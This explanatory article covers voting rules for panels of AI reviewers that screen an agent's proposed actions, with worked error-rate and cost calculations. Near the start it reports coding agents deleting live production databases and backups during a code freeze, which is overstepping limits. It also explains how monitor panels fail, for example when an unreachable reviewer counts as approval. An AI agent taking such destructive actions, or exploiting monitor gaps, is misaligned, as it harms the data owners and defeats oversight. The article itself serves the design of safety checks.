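# Unanimity, majority and any-approver rules for combining several AI reviewers' verdicts

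## What does it mean to combine several reviewers' verdicts?

A panel of AI reviewers is a group of AI models that examine an action another AI system proposes and vote on whether it may go ahead. Suppose an AI agent (a language model that can run commands as well as write text) manages a company's customer database. Storage is running low, so the agent proposes to delete every record that nobody has touched for seven years. Three other models review the command before it runs. Reviewers A and B vote to approve it. Reviewer C votes to block it because the command seems to treat empty date fields as very old dates, and some current customers have empty date fields.

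The company needs a rule that turns these three votes into one decision. The *unanimity rule* allows an action only if every reviewer approves, so C's vote alone stops the deletion. The *majority rule* requires more than half to approve, so the deletion goes ahead. The *any-approver rule* requires only one approval, so the deletion would go ahead even if B had sided with C. Nobody knows at the time of the vote whether C is right. If C has misread the command, blocking the deletion leaves the company paying for storage it doesn't need.

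Fortune (2025) reported that a coding agent from the company Replit wiped a live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything, deleting data on more than 1,200 executives. Nine months later, according to the founder of PocketOS, a small software company, a coding agent deleted the company's production database and backups in nine seconds with one call to the cloud provider (Live Science, *'I violated every principle I was given'*). A person watching the screen could hardly have intervened, so such an action has to be checked before it runs.

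### Where AI panels are in use

Much of the experience with AI panels comes from grading. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes using language models to grade other language models' answers as standard practice, and a panel makes the grade depend less on one model's quirks. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) test how well AI products understand Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. They break each reference answer into single claims. Three models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then vote yes or no on whether the product's answer makes each claim, and the majority decides. The hope in using models from different companies is that they will make different mistakes, but Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, point out that AI judges often share training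 data, prompts and ways of failing.

Panels of AI reviewers also check code. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) built panels of up to six open models to check database queries written by a language model, and accepted a query only when every member called it correct. Commercial products can give the panel less authority. The review service in Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* sends a team of agents over each proposed change to a code base. The agents look for bugs in parallel, check the bugs they have found and rank them by severity, but a person still approves the change.

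The use closest to the database case is screening an agent's actions before they happen. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user before running most commands. Users approved 97% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests that many of them were clicking by reflex. Since August 2026, an automated check has replaced user approval by default for new sessions on several of the company's subscription plans. A single model does the checking in up to two passes, so this is a panel only in a loose sense. The way the two passes combine is still a voting rule, and it is easy to misread.

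### Two ways to be wrong

Every proposed action is either harmful or harmless, and a panel can make a mistake on either kind. A *false approval* is a harmful action that the panel approves, and a *false block* is a harmless action that it blocks. The false approval rate is the share of *harmful* actions that the panel approves, and the false block rate is the share of *harmless* actions that it blocks. If an agent proposes ten harmful actions in a month and the panel approves one, the false approval rate is 10%, regardless of how many harmless actions the agent proposed.

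Many papers use the term "false positive" for one of these mistakes, but they disagree on which. For Ullah and Serwadda, a positive is a query that the panel judges correct, so a false positive is a false approval, meaning a wrong query that the panel accepts. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a false positive is a false block, meaning a harmless action that the check stops. The two false positive rates shouldn't be compared directly, because the first measures a danger and the second an inconvenience.

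A third figure is the *inaction rate*: the share of all proposed actions, harmful or harmless, that do not happen because the panel did not approve them. It lumps good blocks together with bad ones. If $h$ is the share of proposed actions that are harmful, $a$ the false approval rate and $b$ the false block rate, then

$$\text{inaction rate} = h(1-a) + (1-h)\,b.$$

The first term is the harm that the panel prevented, and the second is the useful work that it blocked. When harmful actions are rare, $h$ is close to zero and the inaction rate is nearly the same as the false block rate. A panel that blocks everything has a false approval rate of zero, which makes it look safe, but its inaction rate of 100% shows that it also blocks all useful work.

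### One number behind the three rules

Unanimity, majority and any-approver are all examples of a *k-of-n rule*, under which the action goes ahead if at least $k$ of the $n$ reviewers approve. Li and Hai (2026) use this form to study panels of language models in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. Unanimity sets $k = n$, the any-approver rule sets $k = 1$, and the majority rule sets $k$ to the smallest whole number above $n/2$. For three reviewers, these values are 3, 1 and 2. A tie is not a majority, so under the majority rule a panel of four that splits two against two blocks the action. Larger panels also allow rules without a common name, such as requiring four approvals out of five.

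With three reviewers, an action approved unanimously also has the two approvals needed for a majority, and an action approved by a majority also has the one needed under the any-approver rule. Raising $k$ can therefore never add a false approval or remove a false block. This assumes that reviewers vote the same way under every rule, which is not always a safe assumption. Li and Hai take this trade-off between false approvals and false blocks from the economists Sah and Stiglitz, who studied how organisations screen proposals. The definitions don't determine how many harmless actions a stricter rule stops for each harmful one it catches.

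### Why "AND" and "OR" change places

Programmers often call the unanimity rule the "AND" rule because the action runs if A approves *and* B approves *and* C approves. In terms of blocks, the same rule is an "OR" rule, because the action stops if A blocks *or* B blocks *or* C blocks. In general, if an action needs $k$ of $n$ approvals to run, then $n - k + 1$ blocks stop it.

This matters because fields count different things. In medicine, a "positive" test result is a finding of disease, which corresponds to a reviewer's objection. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* calls "OR" "believe the positive", because one positive result is enough for a diagnosis, and calls "AND" "believe the negative". For a panel of reviewers, the medical "OR" is the unanimity rule, because one objection is enough to block approval.

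*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) uses "consensus" for the rule that a filter acts only when every detector votes that a message is spam. This is the most lenient rule for messages, since one detector that doesn't vote spam is enough to get a message delivered, but readers will probably take "consensus" to mean the strictest rule.

The least ambiguous names for these rules come from access control, the part of computer security that determines who may do what with which file. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML)*, a draft standard for writing such policies, has methods called "deny-overrides" and "permit-overrides". Each is named after the vote that wins even if it is cast only once.

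| | Unanimity rule | Majority rule | Any-approver rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals that let the action through, of 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Blocks that stop it, of 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Logic when votes count approvals | AND | | OR |
| Logic when votes count objections | OR | | AND |
| Access control | deny-overrides | | permit-overrides |
| Medical testing | believe the positive | | believe the negative |
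| Spam filtering | minority | majority | consensus |
| Sah and Stiglitz's terms | hierarchy | | polyarchy |

"Everyone approves" and "nobody blocks" give different results in one case, when a reviewer does not answer. The model may be offline, or may send back something the software can't read. If the software checks only for objections, a crashed reviewer has in effect approved. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) mentions a system from a programming contest that recorded an unreachable judge as a yes. A k-of-n rule counts approvals, so a missing vote has the same effect as a rejection.

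Handschuh and colleagues' own design for screening payments has three outcomes (release, hold and block). The strictest verdict from any source wins, and a source that gives no verdict counts as a hold. A hold is a form of *escalation*, because the panel passes the payment to a person instead of approving or blocking it. An outage therefore stops every payment, so they allow a variant in which the system uses only its fixed rules while the model is down. This variant is for cases where stopping all payments would do more harm than the bad payments the rules would miss.

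### Voting at once or one after another

So far all three reviewers have voted at the same time. If they vote in turn instead, the system can often stop early. It can stop at the first block under unanimity, at the first approval under the any-approver rule, and after two matching votes under majority rule. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses AI judges to spot made-up statements, calls the majority version arbitration: two models vote, and a third votes only if they disagree. This saves a model call whenever the first two agree. Under all three rules, voting in turn gives the same decision as voting at the same time, provided that no reviewer sees the earlier votes.

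In a *cascade*, the strongest model decides alone unless its confidence falls below some threshold, in which case the case passes to the next model. No value of $k$ describes this rule, because the outcome depends on each model's confidence and on the order of the models.

The check in Claude Code's auto mode uses the any-approver rule with $n = 2$. A fast first pass gives a bare yes or no. If it flags the action, the same model looks again and reasons step by step before it answers. The second pass sees only what the first one flagged and can overturn the flag, so an action goes ahead if *either* pass clears it, whereas unanimity would require both to clear it. Anthropic makes up for the loose any-approver rule by making the first pass strict, with instructions to "err on the side of blocking".

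### Votes and scores

That strictness is a second setting, separate from $k$. A reviewer can often give a score rather than just a yes or no, and comparing the score with a cut-off turns it into a vote. Anthropic graded past sessions for harm on such a scale, where 0 meant something fully reversible, like overwriting a scratch file, 7 meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a production database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

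Suppose the three reviewers of the database deletion used this scale, voted to block at 7 or above, and gave it 6, 6 and 9. Two would approve and one would block. Lowering the cut-off to 6 would make all three block, even though their findings and the voting rule stayed the same. A panel's strictness therefore depends on its reviewers' cut-offs as well as its voting rule. Three lenient reviewers under unanimity may let more through than three severe ones under the any-approver rule.

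With scores, the unanimity rule amounts to comparing the highest harm score with the cut-off, the any-approver rule to comparing the lowest, and the majority rule to comparing the middle one. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal advice from language models, takes the median of three judges' scores so that a single unusually harsh or generous judge cannot move the result. The average of 6, 6 and 9, by contrast, is exactly 7, which blocks the deletion even though two of the three reviewers would have approved it. Averaging lets one very alarmed reviewer outweigh two mildly worried ones, which counting yes/no votes cannot do.

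### A worked example

To compare the rules, suppose a panel has three reviewers, each of which approves 95% of harmless actions and 10% of harmful ones. Each reviewer alone therefore has a false block rate of 5% and a false approval rate of 10%. Suppose also that the agent proposes 1,000 actions, 990 harmless and 10 harmful. These are round figures chosen for easy arithmetic, not experimental results.

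All three reviewers examine every action and vote yes or no without seeing each other's votes. The example also starts by assuming that their mistakes are independent. If A approves a harmful action, B is no more likely to approve it too, and if A blocks a harmless action, B is no more likely to block it. A and B will still agree on most of the thousand actions, because both usually approve harmless actions and block harmful ones. The votes are independent only within each of those two groups, and this assumption is the one most likely to fail in practice.

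A single reviewer would on average approve one of the 10 harmful actions and block 49 or 50 of the 990 harmless ones. It would also block the other nine harmful actions, so its inaction rate would be just under 6%. Most of the blocked actions would be harmless because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1. Raising the false block rate by one percentage point would block about ten more harmless actions, which is as many as all the harmful actions combined.

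## How do the three rules perform when reviewers err independently?

In a 1785 essay, the Marquis de Condorcet used probability to work out how often a majority of jurors reaches the right verdict. His result, the *jury theorem*, is still the standard argument for majority voting, including voting by AI models. It assumes that one of two possible verdicts is correct, that every juror has the same probability $p$ of choosing it, with $p$ greater than one half, and that jurors err independently. Under these assumptions, a larger jury (of odd size, to avoid ties) is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and the probability of a correct majority approaches 100% as the jury grows.

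Siscoe (2022), in *Marquis de Condorcet’s Jury Theorem and Democracy*, works through a jury of three in which each juror is right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. Exactly two can be right in three ways, depending on which juror is wrong, and each way has probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 14.4%. The four cases add up to 64.8%. The same sum for any odd number $n$ of jurors is

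$$P_n = \sum_{j=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, p^{j} (1-p)^{n-j}.$$

Here $j$ is the number of jurors who are right, $\binom{n}{j}$ is the number of ways to pick them, and the remaining factors give the probability that exactly those jurors are right.

If AI reviewers err independently and are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time with three reviewers, 83.7% with five and about 92% with eleven. Each added pair of reviewers raises accuracy by less than the pair before it.

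### Why the theorem holds

When two reviewers join a single reviewer under majority rule, they change the outcome only if they both disagree with the first. At 70% accuracy, they correct a mistake with probability 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 14.7%, and overturn a correct decision with probability 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 6.3%. The difference of 8.4 percentage points raises accuracy from 70% to 78.4%. In larger panels, two new reviewers can change the outcome only when the old panel was within one vote of the opposite result, but corrections still outnumber new mistakes by 7 to 3. For reviewers with accuracy $p$, the ratio is $p$ to $1-p$, so adding reviewers helps if $p$ is above one half and hurts if it is below.

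The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. With many votes, the share that are correct settles close to $p$, the probability that any one vote is correct. If $p$ is above one half, the majority is therefore almost certainly right.

Reviewers who are barely better than chance need a large panel to be reliable. According to *Odds Law* (2026), the number of votes needed for a given reliability grows in proportion to $1/(p-\tfrac12)^2$, so halving a reviewer's edge over chance roughly quadruples the panel. Siscoe's jurors, who are right 60% of the time, have half the edge of reviewers who are right 70% of the time. It takes 25 of these jurors to reach 84.6% accuracy, about what five of the 70% reviewers achieve.

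Reporting only the majority's decision also loses information about how likely it is to be right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) considers 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, with a fair coin to break ties. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote splits eight to six. In that case, six votes on each side cancel out, which leaves the equivalent of two advisers who agree.

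Assuming that reviewers are equally accurate simplifies the formula, but the theorem's large-panel result holds without that assumption. When accuracy varies, however, adding reviewers doesn't always help. If one reviewer is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, a majority of the three is right only 79.2% of the time, which is worse than the best reviewer alone.

### One accuracy figure hides two error rates

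Condorcet's $p$ does not distinguish between kinds of mistake, which is a serious limitation for a panel that guards against rare harm. In the running example, 990 of the 1,000 proposed actions are harmless, so a reviewer that approves everything is right 99% of the time. The three reviewers in the example are each right only about 95% of the time. A majority vote among reviewers that approve everything would also be right 99% of the time, but it would let through every harmful action.

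The Stanford Encyclopedia also sets out a stricter version, the Conditional Jury Theorem, which requires each judge to be right more than half the time both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. Overall accuracy above one half doesn't guarantee this, because a judge can do very badly on the rarer kind of case without lowering the average much. For AI reviewers, this means each must approve more than half of harmless actions and fewer than half of harmful ones. The reviewers in the example meet both conditions, approving 95% of harmless actions and 10% of harmful ones.

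Jury theorems also usually hold the voting rule fixed and vary the jury's size. Someone who already has three reviewers needs to know how changing the rule affects that panel's combined verdict.

### The error rates of a k-of-n rule

Let $p$ now be the probability that a reviewer *approves* an action, whether or not approval is correct. Pick any $j$ of the $n$ reviewers. The probability that exactly those $j$ approve and the others block is $p^j(1-p)^{n-j}$. There are $\binom{n}{j}$ such groups, and the action goes ahead if $j$ is at least $k$. The probability that the panel approves is therefore

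$$A(n,k,p) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j}.$$

Li and Hai apply this formula once with the approval probability for good cases and once with the approval probability for bad ones. In the running example, the false approval rate is $A(n,k,0.10)$ and the false block rate is $1 - A(n,k,0.95)$.

For three reviewers, the sum reduces to a short expression under each rule:

- Unanimity approves with probability $p^3$.
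- The majority rule approves with probability $3p^2(1-p) + p^3$, which equals $3p^2 - 2p^3$.
- The any-approver rule approves with probability $1-(1-p)^3$, because it blocks only if all three block.

Unanimity lets through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of harmful actions. Under the majority rule, exactly two reviewers can approve in three ways, each with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, and all three can approve in one way, so 2.8% of harmful actions get through. The any-approver rule stops a harmful action only if all three reviewers reject it, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, so 27.1% get through. The table also gives the false block rates and the same figures for a panel of five.

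| | False approvals, 3 reviewers | False blocks, 3 reviewers | False approvals, 5 reviewers | False blocks, 5 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity rule | 0.1% | 14.3% | 0.001% | 22.6% |
| Majority rule | 2.8% | 0.73% | 0.86% | 0.12% |
| Any-approver rule | 27.1% | 0.0125% | 41.0% | 0.00003% |

Only the majority rule improves on both error rates of a single reviewer, which approves 10% of harmful actions and blocks 5% of harmless ones. Unanimity approves a hundredth as many harmful actions as a single reviewer but blocks almost three times as many harmless ones. The any-approver rule blocks 1/400 as many harmless actions but approves nearly three times as many harmful ones.

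Under unanimity, a harmful action is approved only if all three reviewers get it wrong, so their false approval rates multiply. A harmless action is blocked if even one reviewer gets it wrong, so their false block rates nearly add up. If each reviewer blocks 5% of harmless actions, the sum is 15%, but the true rate is 14.3% because two reviewers sometimes block the same action. Under the any-approver rule, false block rates multiply and false approval rates nearly add up. The same arithmetic applies when some reviewers are better than others. If three reviewers approve 5%, 10% and 20% of harmful actions, only 0.1% are approved under unanimity.

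This also explains why the two extreme rules become more lopsided as panels grow. Each judge added to Ullah and Serwadda's unanimous panels was "another chance to veto". Sasahara and colleagues describe a panel of 20 advisers, each right 90% of the time, whose majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases. Yet at least two advisers take each side in about 61% of cases, which can happen without any defective adviser because each of the 20 has a small chance of error. If those advisers reviewed harmless actions, all 20 would approve only 12% of them, so the unanimity rule would block the other 88%.

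*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) reports results from AI classifiers that identify speakers in recordings of city council meetings. Requiring two classifiers to agree before labelling someone a member of the public made the label most reliable, with 93.0% of those labels correct. Accepting the label from either of two classifiers found the largest share of public speakers, 85.4%. A majority of three gave the best balance and was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% for its members. The rules rank as the theory predicts, but the majority improved on its members by less than it would have if their mistakes had been independent, in which case it would have been right about 94% of the time.

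### Hierarchies and polyarchies

Sah and Stiglitz found the same trade-off when they compared a centralised bureaucracy with a market, assuming that the people in both make equally many mistakes. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) reduces each system to two decision makers who judge whether proposed projects are good or bad.

In a *hierarchy*, a lower bureau examines each project and passes the ones it approves to a higher bureau, which must also approve them. If each bureau approves a project with probability $p$, both approve it with probability $p^2$. In a *polyarchy*, either of two firms can take up a project on its own, so one firm can still accept a project that the other rejects. At least one firm accepts it with probability $p + (1-p)p$, or $p(2-p)$. The hierarchy uses the unanimity rule, and the polyarchy uses the any-approver rule.

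Two reviewers from the running example, arranged as a hierarchy, where both must approve, would approve 90.25% of harmless actions and 1% of harmful ones. Arranged as a polyarchy, where either can approve, they would approve 99.75% and 19%. The hierarchy therefore rejects more good projects and the polyarchy accepts more bad ones. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986, show that a polyarchy accepts a larger share of every kind of project that the reviewers sometimes accept and sometimes reject, wherever the line between good and bad is drawn. They compare a hierarchy to an electrical circuit with switches in series, where one open switch stops the current, and a polyarchy to one with switches in parallel, where one closed switch lets it through.

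The gap between $p(2-p)$ and $p^2$ is $2p(1-p)$, which is the probability that the two reviewers disagree. The two systems differ only in what they do after a split vote. Sah and Stiglitz consider the case where good and bad projects are equally common and the gain from a good one equals the loss from a bad one. They find that the polyarchy then does better if each member is more likely to reject a good project than to accept a bad one. The example's reviewers err more often on harmful actions (10%) than on harmless ones (5%), so the hierarchy would suit them better under these assumptions. The result can reverse if harmful actions are rarer than harmless ones or the two kinds of error are not equally serious.

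A panel can also combine the two structures. Suppose four reviewers form two pairs, and an action goes ahead if both members of at least one pair approve. With the running example's reviewers, this arrangement approves 1.99% of harmful actions and blocks 0.95% of harmless ones, both lower than a single reviewer's rates. No value of $k$ describes it, because two approvals are enough only if they come from the same pair. Replacing each of the four reviewers with such a group of four makes a panel of 16 with both error rates below 0.1%. Sah and Stiglitz conclude that repeating the construction can bring screening arbitrarily close to perfect, provided the members do better than random guessing. The obstacle in their model is the cost of so many reviews.

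### When a majority makes things worse

Majority voting improved both error rates in the example because the reviewers were right more often than not on both kinds of action. Suppose instead that each reviewer catches only 25% of harmful actions, while still approving 95% of harmless ones. A majority of three catches a harmful action only if at least two reviewers do, which happens 15.6% of the time, less often than a single reviewer catches one. Under unanimity, one objection blocks the action, so the panel catches 57.8%.

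Overall accuracy would hide this failure. If 990 of every 1,000 actions are harmless, a single such reviewer is right about 94.3% of the time and the majority about 98.4%. The majority approves more harmful actions than the single reviewer does, but it corrects so many false blocks that its overall accuracy is still higher.

For three reviewers, the majority rule adds $p(1-p)(2p-1)$ to an approval probability of $p$. This amount is positive if $p$ is above one half and negative if it is below, so majority voting makes the reviewers' usual verdict on each kind of action even more common. Iyengar (2026) writes in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, "Majority voting amplifies whatever most calls believe."

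In *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026), an automated checker wrongly accepts a bad item with probability 25%. Requiring a majority of three independent runs to approve the item reduces this to 15.6%, while accepting it on any single approval raises it to 57.8%. The same arithmetic applies if 25% is instead the probability that a reviewer correctly detects harm, so a majority rule would reduce the chance of detection to 15.6%.

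Some of the individual judges that Ullah and Serwadda tested were this lenient, accepting more than 60% of incorrect queries. If three judges each accepted 60% of incorrect queries and erred independently, a majority rule would accept 64.8% of them and a unanimity rule 21.6%. The same calculation that shows why Siscoe's jury was better than its jurors shows why the majority here is worse than a single judge, since each judge is usually wrong about these queries.

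Iyengar also gives an exact test for whether repeated majority checks improve the quality of accepted items. Quality falls if the checks raise the acceptance rate of wrong items by a larger factor than that of correct ones. For the lenient reviewers above, the majority rule raises the approval rate from 75% to 84.4% for harmful actions (a factor of 1.125) and from 95% to 99.3% for harmless ones (about 1.045), so a larger share of the approved actions is harmful. A rise in false approvals alone wouldn't prove that quality fell, since approvals of harmless actions could have risen by a larger factor.

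Unanimity has a weaker requirement. Reviewers need only approve harmless actions more often than harmful ones, even if they miss most of the harm. *Odds Law* shows that when every check must pass, each check multiplies the odds that an accepted item is good by the ratio of its approval rate for good items to its approval rate for bad ones. A reviewer that approves 95% of harmless actions and 75% of harmful ones multiplies the odds by about 1.27, and three of them together roughly double the odds. They also block 14.3% of harmless actions, as in the original example, because each reviewer's approval rate for harmless actions is unchanged.

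A larger panel can catch most harmful actions while blocking few harmless ones if it sets a threshold between a simple majority and unanimity. As a panel of lenient reviewers grows, the share that approve settles near 95% for harmless actions and near 75% for harmful ones, so any threshold between those two shares will eventually separate the two kinds of action almost perfectly. A simple majority, at 50%, is below both shares, so adding reviewers makes it approve nearly everything. With 20 lenient reviewers, a majority would catch less than 2% of harmful actions. Requiring 18 approvals would catch about 91% of them and block about 7.5% of the harmless ones, as long as the reviewers' mistakes are independent.

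## How many approvals should be required, given what each mistake costs?

Requiring 18 approvals out of 20 instead of 17 stops more harm but also more useful work. Which is better depends on both the error rates and the *cost ratio*, the loss from one false approval divided by the loss from one false block. If wrongly blocking the database deletion costs the company $20 in storage and staff time, and wrongly approving it costs $100,000 in repairs, the cost ratio is 5,000. For criminal law, Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2019), in *Accuracy of Verdicts under Different Jury Sizes and Voting Rules*, cite the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which amounts to a cost ratio of about 10.

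### From costs to a number of approvals

Let one false block cost 1 unit and one false approval cost $C$ units, so that $C$ is the cost ratio. With $h$ as the share of harmful actions, $a$ as the false approval rate and $b$ as the false block rate, the expected loss per proposed action is

$$L = hCa + (1-h)b.$$

The best rule makes $L$ as small as possible. To find it, suppose that $j$ of $n$ reviewers have approved an action. Approving it loses $C$ if it is harmful, and blocking it loses 1 if it is harmless. Approval is therefore the better bet when the action is at least $C$ times as likely to be harmless as harmful. If each reviewer approves harmless actions with probability $p_1$ and harmful ones with probability $p_2$, and they err independently, Bayes' rule turns this into

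$$\left(\frac{p_1}{p_2}\right)^{j}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_2}\right)^{n-j} \;\ge\; \frac{hC}{1-h}.$$

The left side is the *likelihood ratio* of the votes, or how many times more likely this result is for a harmless action than for a harmful one. The right side is the threshold this ratio must exceed, which rises with the share of harmful actions and with the cost ratio.

In the running example, each approval multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, and each block divides it by 0.90/0.05, or 18, so changing one block to an approval multiplies the ratio by 171. Since more approvals raise the ratio, the best policy is to require some minimum number of them. If the reviewers are independent and equally good, no other way of combining their votes has a lower expected loss than the best k-of-n rule.

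Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, derive the same result for committees that screen investment projects. They write $q$ for $p_1/p_2$, $r$ for $(1-p_1)/(1-p_2)$ and $\beta$ for the bar $hC/(1-h)$. The best $k$ then satisfies

$$r^{\,n-k}q^{\,k} \;\ge\; \beta \;\ge\; r^{\,n-k+1}q^{\,k-1}.$$

The first inequality means that $k$ approvals are enough to justify acting, and the second that $k-1$ are not.

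Their Proposition I gives a shortcut. If $\beta$ equals 1, so that approving actions without any review would break even, and reviewers make both kinds of error equally often, majority rule is best. If $\beta$ is above 1 and reviewers approve harmful actions more often than they block harmless ones, the best rule is majority or something stricter. If $\beta$ is below 1 and reviewers block harmless actions more often than they approve harmful ones, the best rule is majority or something more lenient. The proposition does not cover the mixed cases. The example's reviewers approve 10% of harmful actions and block 5% of harmless ones, and $\beta$ reaches 1 at a cost ratio of 99, so the proposition rules out the any-approver rule above 99, while the full condition rules it out at much lower ratios.

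### The bands for three reviewers

With three reviewers and 1% of actions harmful, four results are possible.

| Approvals out of 3 | Likelihood ratio | Harmless actions for each harmful one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00017 | 0.017 |
| 1 | 0.029 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 496 |
| 3 | 857 | 84,900 |

The last column also gives the cost ratios at which the best rule changes. Among actions with exactly two approvals, 496 are harmless for each harmful one, so approving them pays only if one false approval costs less than 496 false blocks. The any-approver rule is therefore best up to a cost ratio of about 2.9, the majority rule from there to about 496, and the unanimity rule from 496 to about 84,900. (Below 0.017, reviewing is pointless and the company should approve everything.)

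Counting errors confirms the boundary at 496. If 1,000 of 100,000 actions are harmful, the majority rule makes 28 false approvals and about 718 false blocks, while unanimity makes 1 false approval and about 14,120 false blocks. Switching to unanimity prevents 27 false approvals but adds about 13,402 false blocks, or 496 for each false approval prevented.

Above 84,900, even three approvals do not justify acting, because about one unanimously approved action in 85,000 is still harmful. Sah and Stiglitz exclude this case by assuming that some acceptance rule makes a profit, but someone guarding against catastrophic actions can't assume that. The 84,900 boundary also assumes that reviewers make errors independently, and it is lower if they share mistakes.

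The database deletion has a cost ratio of 5,000, which puts it in the unanimity band, so reviewer C's objection should stop it. A majority should decide on an edit that costs ten times as much to undo as to postpone.

### How often the agent proposes harm

The boundaries move almost in proportion when the share of harmful actions changes.

| Share of actions that are harmful | Any-approver gives way to majority | Majority gives way to unanimity | Unanimity gives way to blocking everything |
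|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 29 | 5,010 | 857,000 |
| 1% | 2.9 | 496 | 84,900 |
| 10% | 0.26 | 45 | 7,720 |

With a cost ratio of 1,000 and equally good reviewers, majority rule is the better rule if one action in a thousand is harmful, and unanimity is better if one in a hundred is. A lone objection is much more likely to be a mistake with the safer agent, because there are many more harmless actions for each harmful one. A company that switches to a safer agent may therefore have reason to relax the panel's rule, even if it has learned nothing new about the panel.

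### Choosing the panel's size and its rule together

As a panel grows, the best $k$ rises, but by less than the number of reviewers added. Sah and Stiglitz show this with a normal approximation to the binomial formula. If reviewers make both kinds of error equally often, the best $k$ rises by one for every two new members. It rises faster if they are more likely to approve a harmful action than to block a harmless one, as in the running example, where the best $k$ is the smallest whole number that satisfies

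$$k \;\ge\; \frac{n\ln 18 + \ln \beta}{\ln 171} \;\approx\; 0.56\,n + \frac{\ln\beta}{5.14}.$$

The costs affect only the second term, which doesn't grow with the size of the panel. Making false approvals 171 times as costly adds one required approval, whether the panel has three members or thirty. In a very large panel, the best threshold is close to 56% of the members at almost any cost ratio.

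Unanimity is therefore a far more extreme rule for five reviewers than for three. When 1% of actions are harmful, requiring four approvals out of five is best at cost ratios from 262 to about 44,800, and unanimity is best only above that. The next table gives the expected loss per 1,000 actions, measured in false blocks, at a cost ratio of 1,000.

| Reviewers | Majority rule | Unanimity rule | Best rule |
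|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 287 | 151 | 151 (3 of 3) |
| 5 | 87 | 224 | 27 (4 of 5) |
| 7 | 27 | 299 | 5.5 (5 of 7) |

Adding two reviewers to a panel of three raises the loss from 151 to 224 if approval must still be unanimous. Requiring only four approvals out of five cuts the loss to 27. Guerra and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about criminal juries, using a loss function that also penalizes hung juries, which reach no verdict. In their model, accurate verdicts can come from either a large jury that need not be unanimous or a small one that must be.

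Reviews cost money too. Going from three reviewers to five adds 2,000 reviews per 1,000 actions and saves the equivalent of 124 false blocks, so it is worthwhile if a review costs less than about 6% as much as a false block. Going from five to seven is worthwhile only if a review costs less than about 1% as much. Sah and Stiglitz find that when reviewers become more expensive, the best panel has fewer members and a lower $k$, but its size falls by more than $k$ does.

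These calculations assume that each new reviewer brings fresh information. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, use a small set of labelled cases to check this before paying for another AI judge. They distinguish judges that improve the whole panel from specialists that help only on some kinds of case and from "copies" that add nothing beyond the other judges.

### When some reviewers are better than others

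A k-of-n rule gives every approval the same weight, which wastes information if one reviewer is much better than the rest. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, found the best weights for independent voters of unequal accuracy. As Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, restate the result, a voter who is right with probability $p$ gets the weight

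$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

and the side with the larger total weight wins. This assumes that both answers are equally likely beforehand and that accuracy is all that counts.

In the earlier panel, one reviewer is right 90% of the time and the other two are right 60% of the time, which gives them weights of 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The best reviewer outweighs the other two combined, so the weighted vote always matches its verdict and is right 90% of the time, compared with 79.2% for a plain majority. If all the weights are equal, the weighted vote is an ordinary majority vote, and *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) points out that this is the case for repeated answers from a single language model.

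Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, add one term for the prior odds and one for the stakes. If these two terms together outweigh all the voters, the decision maker should ignore the panel, which is what happens above 84,900 in the example. Their theorem still gives each voter a single accuracy. For a reviewer with two different error rates, a formula in Balasubramanian and colleagues gives the weight

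$$w = \ln\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{(1-p_1)\,p_2}.$$

Each reviewer in the running example has a weight of ln 171, or about 5.1.

If reviewer A improves so that it approves 99% of harmless actions and only 1% of harmful ones, its weight rises to 9.2, while B and C stay at 5.1. At a cost ratio of 1,000, with 1% of actions harmful, the approvals need a total weight of at least 12.7. A and either B or C together reach that total, but B and C together do not. The best rule therefore requires approval from A and at least one of B and C. Per 1,000 actions, its mistakes are equivalent to 31 false blocks, compared with 106 for unanimity, 121 for majority, 1,981 for the any-approver rule and 110 for following A alone. No fixed number of approvals $k$ can reproduce this rule, because whether two approvals are enough depends on whose they are.

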